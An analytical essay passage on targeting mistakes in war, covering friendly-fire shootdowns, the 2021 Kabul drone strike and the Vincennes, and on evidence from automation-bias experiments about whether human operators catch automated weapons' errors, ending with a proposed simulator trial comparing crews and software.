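Albergotti suggests that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images would have revealed the school. That is plausible for a system assigned to look for contradictions. Software could compare every target with public maps and recent pictures and send mismatches to an analyst, which some targeting experts now recommend, according to The Decoder. But a model that received only the old database entry would have made the same mistake.

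A live sensor might also have helped. The sky over Minab was clear that morning. After bombs began to fall on Tehran, the school had telephoned parents to collect their children, and some children were waiting for them about ten minutes before the explosions, according to a resident who spoke to the Associated Press. A drone over the site could have shown small figures in the yard and adults arriving to collect them. Software of the kind Lewis proposed warns a crew about people in the target area, so it would not have had to identify the building as a school. Preventing the strike would still have required a camera over the target and someone with the time and authority to stop it.

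## Do human operators catch the machine's mistakes?

Rules that keep a person in charge of a weapon help only if that person is often right when the machine is wrong. People would have to identify targets well on their own and continue to do so after seeing the machine's answer. Combat records give reason to doubt the first, and experiments give stronger reason to doubt the second.

### Four jets in nine months

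The United States apparently lost four fighters to friendly fire in roughly the first nine months of the 2026 war with Iran. Three were F-15Es that went down over Kuwait on 2 March. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Neither the CENTCOM statement nor the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, identifies the shooter.

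The rest comes from the press. According to TWZ, the Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, citing three people familiar with initial reports. Sources in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) also suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and said ground fire was no longer the leading theory. Janes says the claim that a single fighter shot down all three F-15s is uncorroborated.

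If these accounts are right, poor visibility does not explain the shootdowns. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes an unconfirmed video in which the F/A-18 and an F-15E appear close together in a clear sky. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick he had "genuinely no idea how someone could make this mistake". The pilot thought one accidental launch was conceivable, but not three.

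A former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an attacker should send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes back, fly closer to identify the aircraft by sight. According to the pilot, even a jet with its transponder off is not a target unless it shows hostile intent. It is not known whether the F-15Es had their IFF on, but someone either skipped the later checks or carried them out wrongly.

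Visual identification by people can also be unreliable. In 1994 the pilots of two American F-15s misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by sight over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people. Abraham (2026) reports in *Iran war* that a government review later found failures of command, communication and coordination as well as of aircraft identification.

The fourth jet, an F-16, was lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, quote a preliminary American assessment that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". The pilot survived, and the full investigation continues. The military did not say whether anything had hit the F-16, according to the Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'*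 (2026), but Abraham reports that an unnamed official confirmed to the agency that American forces had fired on it.

Other evidence in the press fits that explanation. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US probes possible friendly fire in F-16 downing over Hormuz*, an official said that intelligence agencies had detected no flashes on the ground, and intercepted messages reportedly showed Iranian officials asking one another who had shot down the jet. But nobody has publicly explained how the other aircraft chose its target, or whether its crew was relying on a radar, a data link or their own eyes, so we can't yet tell how much of the blame lies with people and how much with machines. The Pentagon has dropped the term "friendly fire" and will call all such attacks "Incorrect Targeting".

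An ally shot down three of the four F-15Es on the Congressional Research Service's list of destroyed aircraft. Like Patriot's 18 per cent in 2003, this share depends on how many jets the enemy shot down, so it is not an error rate. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of times allied pilots and missile crews encountered a friendly jet and did not fire.

### Misidentified civilians

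Larry Lewis, who has the best data on mistakes on the ground, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification in his paper for CNA (2018). Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. A sniper shot a farmer in a ditch after a firefight, thinking he was a combatant. A helicopter crew expecting an ambush attacked a convoy carrying women and children. Soldiers also misidentified each other, and fratricide caused 17 per cent of American casualties in the major combat phase of the Iraq war in 2003.

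CNA's later *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* draws on a larger sample, more than 2,000 incidents over 20 years, and finds 12 pathways to civilian harm. The summary of an earlier version, CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), groups the causes into three types of collateral damage and two types of misidentification. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because a more accurate bomb spares people near the target only when the target itself is correct. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that such a bomb has no value when the attacker has mistaken civilians for the target.

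All these incidents ended in harm, so they show how people go wrong but not how often. A machine would have to be extraordinarily good to beat soldiers who shot ten of the million farmers they looked at, but not to beat soldiers who shot ten of a thousand.

The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul and found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the strike to errors in execution combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The analysts had been told to look for a white Toyota, and they interpreted everything the driver of one did as preparation for an attack. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) reports that he also concluded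 that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed.

Said recommended giving someone on the strike team the job of challenging its conclusions. That fits the facts better than adding time or observers, because the team had plenty of both but everyone had started from the same belief.

Commanders denied that the strike pointed to a wider problem. In PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, Lewis disagreed, saying he had seen the same patterns "over and over again" in thousands of strikes, and he has the better evidence. Some evidence also suggests that the patterns can change. From 2009, the coalition in Afghanistan did more of the work at the planning stage, such as establishing what normal civilian activity in an area looked like before an operation, so soldiers had fewer judgements to make under fire. According to CNA, civilian casualties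 fell with no apparent harm to the missions.

### When the machine answers first

A person checking a machine has a different task from one working alone, because the machine's answer is already on the screen. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes two kinds of error that such a person can make. They may miss something because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission) or follow a wrong instruction from the machine (an error of commission).

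In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how students in a simple flight simulator responded when a computer aid made mistakes. Some students had an aid that was usually right as well as instruments that were always right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, while those without it responded to the same events 97 per cent of the time. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases.

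Professional training did not remove the problem. In a related simulator study, Mosier and her colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message with none of the other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, and many later remembered confirming signs that had not been there. This result makes it less strange that the Vincennes crew remembered codes that were not on the ship's tapes.

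In the largest experiment on identifying aircraft, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received a suggestion and could change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI, and how competent the adviser was said to be.

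People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Responses also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. A short course on a new system might therefore make operators worse at checking it, if they learn enough to be impressed by the system but too little to know where it fails. The participants were members of the public at a computer, not under attack, so the results show whether operators may trust a system too much or too little, but are a poor guide to how often a trained crew would accept a false track.

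Two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, also published in 2024, simulated the decision to kill more closely. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images with symbols that marked enemies and civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed with them, participants usually reversed their decision, and they became much less accurate than they had been without help. The task was deliberately hard, so they had reason to doubt their memories, but less reason to trust a robot that had shown no sign of being more accurate.

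A person and a machine together usually do no better than the better of the two alone, according to a 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of 106 experiments, mostly outside the military. The combination beat people working alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the two by about 0.23. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved a decision. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

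This finding implies that human supervision starts to worsen performance as the machine improves. But it doesn't apply directly to weapons, because most of the experiments measured overall accuracy, which counts every kind of error equally. A person who can only veto shots may lower overall accuracy by stopping some justified ones, yet still save airliners. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

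### Showing the evidence instead of an answer

In 1990, after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy began a research programme on tactical decision-making under stress, known as TADMUS. One group of researchers built an experimental display for a ship's captain and the officer who advises him. It plotted each aircraft's movements over time, so they could see a climbing airliner as a rising line instead of comparing successive altitude readings. Another panel listed the evidence for and against a track being a threat, and the assumptions needed to explain away any evidence that did not fit.

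Pairs of experienced officers then worked through simulated encounters with and without the display. With it, they needed significantly fewer exchanges to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These are good results from suitable participants, but none of the three measures shows how many harmless aircraft the officers fired on. A crew that defends itself more promptly could in principle make that mistake more often.

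The programme also developed training. In one exercise, an officer who had decided that an aircraft was hostile had to imagine that an infallible crystal ball had shown he was wrong, and then explain the evidence some other way. If he found an explanation, he had to imagine that it was wrong too, and find another. The exercise gives an officer practice in challenging his own conclusion, which is the job Said wanted a colleague to do in Kabul. It would probably have helped most on the Vincennes, where the screen showed contrary evidence. It would have helped less in the Patriot van, where the screen showed little such evidence.

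### One kind of weapon, two ways of running it

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are similar systems operated differently, which makes them something like a natural comparison. Kahn and colleagues compare their modes, which cover much the same range, from identifying targets by hand to firing unless a person intervenes.

The Army relied more on the machine than the Navy did. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default and warned that the time for decisions about ballistic missiles was "very limited". On Navy ships, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when the ship is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual told officers that the IFF might well be malfunctioning, and that if a contact didn't reply, they should send as many aircraft as possible to look at it. If time was short, they had to assume it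 was an enemy.

Human operators failed to stop Patriot's mistakes in 2003. In at least some cases, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong track. Kahn and colleagues quote another researcher's conclusion that such a system "in the hands of an inadequately trained staff" is in effect fully automated. They present the Vincennes as the opposite failure, in which a crew taught to rely on its own judgement disregarded the machine when it was right. They conclude that a policy of relying on either the machine or the crew can fail, and that a service should choose its policy to suit the weapon and the mission.

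That is sensible, but the comparison cannot show which policy is safer, because it rests on a few accidents, 15 years apart, in very different situations. It also overstates how well Aegis performed. Kahn and colleagues write that the system identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft, but the inquiry found that it displayed a climbing track labelled "unknown assumed enemy", with a code that military aircraft also use. The month after their report came out, the Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet while its IFF was faulty. The crew knew less about that fault than they would have suspected from reading the 1991 manual.

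### What makes a check worth having

An example with invented figures shows what an operator has to do to be useful. Suppose a machine raises 100 alarms, of which 90 are real threats and 10 are false.

| Operator | Real threats engaged, of 90 | False alarms engaged, of 10 | Engagements that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Rejects one alarm in ten at random | 81 | 9 | 90% |
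| Rejects 80% of false alarms and 2% of real ones | 88 | 2 | 98% |
| Rejects 90% of false alarms and 30% of real ones | 63 | 1 | 98% |

By Bayes' rule, an operator's approval multiplies the odds that a target is real by the chance of approving a real threat divided by the chance of approving a false alarm. This ratio is 0.98 / 0.20, or 4.9, for the operator in the third row. It is 1 for the operator who rejects alarms at random, so the remaining shots are no more likely to be right than they would be without the operator, and nine threats get through. The operator in the last row, who may be anxious after an earlier accident, prevents nearly all the fratricide but lets 27 attackers through.

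An operator's chance of approving a false alarm has to be measured on cases the machine got wrong. An officer may recognise 95 per cent of friendly jets overall but only a few of those the machine takes for missiles, because a jet diving straight at a radar is easy for both to mistake for one. Sensors with a shared cause of error have the same problem. The operator therefore needs information the machine did not use, such as a neighbouring battery's reading, a flight schedule or a report from another aircraft close enough to look. A second person reading the same symbol on the same screen adds very little.

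Using that source takes time. Suppose a missile will arrive 60 seconds after detection, the system needs 10 seconds to form a track, and the interceptor must leave 25 seconds before impact. That leaves the crew 25 seconds. A 20-second phone call would fit only if somebody answered at once and the crew decided immediately afterwards. Against an aircraft five minutes away, the crew could make the call, send a warning and still have time to think. But a crew with enough time may still not check. The Kabul team had hours and never looked for evidence that it was wrong.

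Practice with false alarms matters because operators rarely meet them in actual use. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A good machine's mistakes are also rare, so the better it gets, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a given error. Airports respond by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. A missile crew could practise in the same way on a simulator, with friendly jets that the software has labelled as missiles.

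Automation also gives operators less routine practice. Kahn and colleagues describe the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot switched off and the crew stalled the aircraft. Critics worried that pilots had been so well protected by automation that they had lost the skill to fly without it. Air defence crews who let software identify every track in peacetime may likewise lack the skill to identify tracks themselves when it fails.

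Finally, the person must be able and willing to stop the shot. Airliners divide control between pilot and software in two ways. An Airbus prevents the pilot from exceeding certain limits, while a Boeing warns the pilot but lets the pilot override the warning. A weapon could combine these approaches by letting software refuse a shot, for example into a busy airline corridor, but not start one. The person and the program would then each hold a veto. This would protect against mistakes by either one but would also lead to more missed attacks.

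Formal authority isn't always enough. The captain of the Sides kept his doubts to himself in 1988, and the Gettysburg's order to cease fire came minutes after others in the strike group had noticed that something was wrong. Crews also need to know that calling a stop by mistake will not end their careers.

### Missiles that do not wait

The strongest objection to this comes from missile defence. A battery facing a salvo may have a few seconds for each missile, and an operator who calls a neighbouring unit about the first could be killed before the third arrives. If a human check cannot add information in that time, requiring one gets people killed without protecting anyone.

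This is largely right for ballistic missiles, but it applies only to the last few seconds, and people can do much of the checking earlier. A ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometres finishes its boost phase at about 1,700 metres a second, and usually comes down faster than any crewed jet in service can fly. Before a raid, a commander could limit automatic fire to tracks that are falling faster than, say, 1,000 metres a second. The software would then mistake an ordinary jet for a permitted target only if it badly mismeasured how fast the jet was falling.

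The limit could not have separated the Tornado from an anti-radiation missile, which Patriot took it for, because those missiles fly at speeds closer to those of jets. It also would not rule out a false ballistic track like the one in Hawley's account of the F/A-18, in which the interceptor hit a real jet near a nonexistent missile. In those cases, only waiting, clear airspace or better software would help.

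In a paper for CNA, Lewis suggests starting with autonomous weapons where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as in underwater and air defence. Air defence is a doubtful example, because missile crews shot down Flight 655 and Flight 752 while both airliners were broadcasting their identity. The example works for a battery that shoots only at falling missiles, but much less well for one that also shoots at aircraft.

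### Comparing crews, machines and both together

In 2018 Lewis urged governments to compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong target. For air defence, armed forces could do this in simulators they already own. Testers would add attacks, failed transponders and false tracks to recorded traffic, and trained crews would work through it. One group would see only the sensor data. Another would also see the software's labels and recommendations, as operators do now. A third would have the same labels, plus a separate source of information, and would have practised with false alarms beforehand. The software would also process the same recordings without a crew.

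The testers would adjust the software's threshold until it missed as many attacks as the crews did. Otherwise, either one could look more accurate just because it fired less. They would then count the friendly and civilian aircraft that the software and the crews each shot down. Repeating the trial with 10 seconds, one minute and five minutes to decide would show how much time the crews need for a human check to be useful.

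The main difficulty is that the false alarm must surprise the crew, so it has to follow hours of routine traffic in which the software was right. Each crew can be tested only once, because a crew that has met one false track in an afternoon will suspect the next. If ordinary crews catch 20 per cent of the software's false alarms and specially prepared ones catch 50 per cent, the test would need about 40 crews in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. With three groups, that means 120 crews for one time limit and 360 for all three time limits. That is a large number for an experiment, but each crew would be needed for only a day, and many would be due for training anyway.
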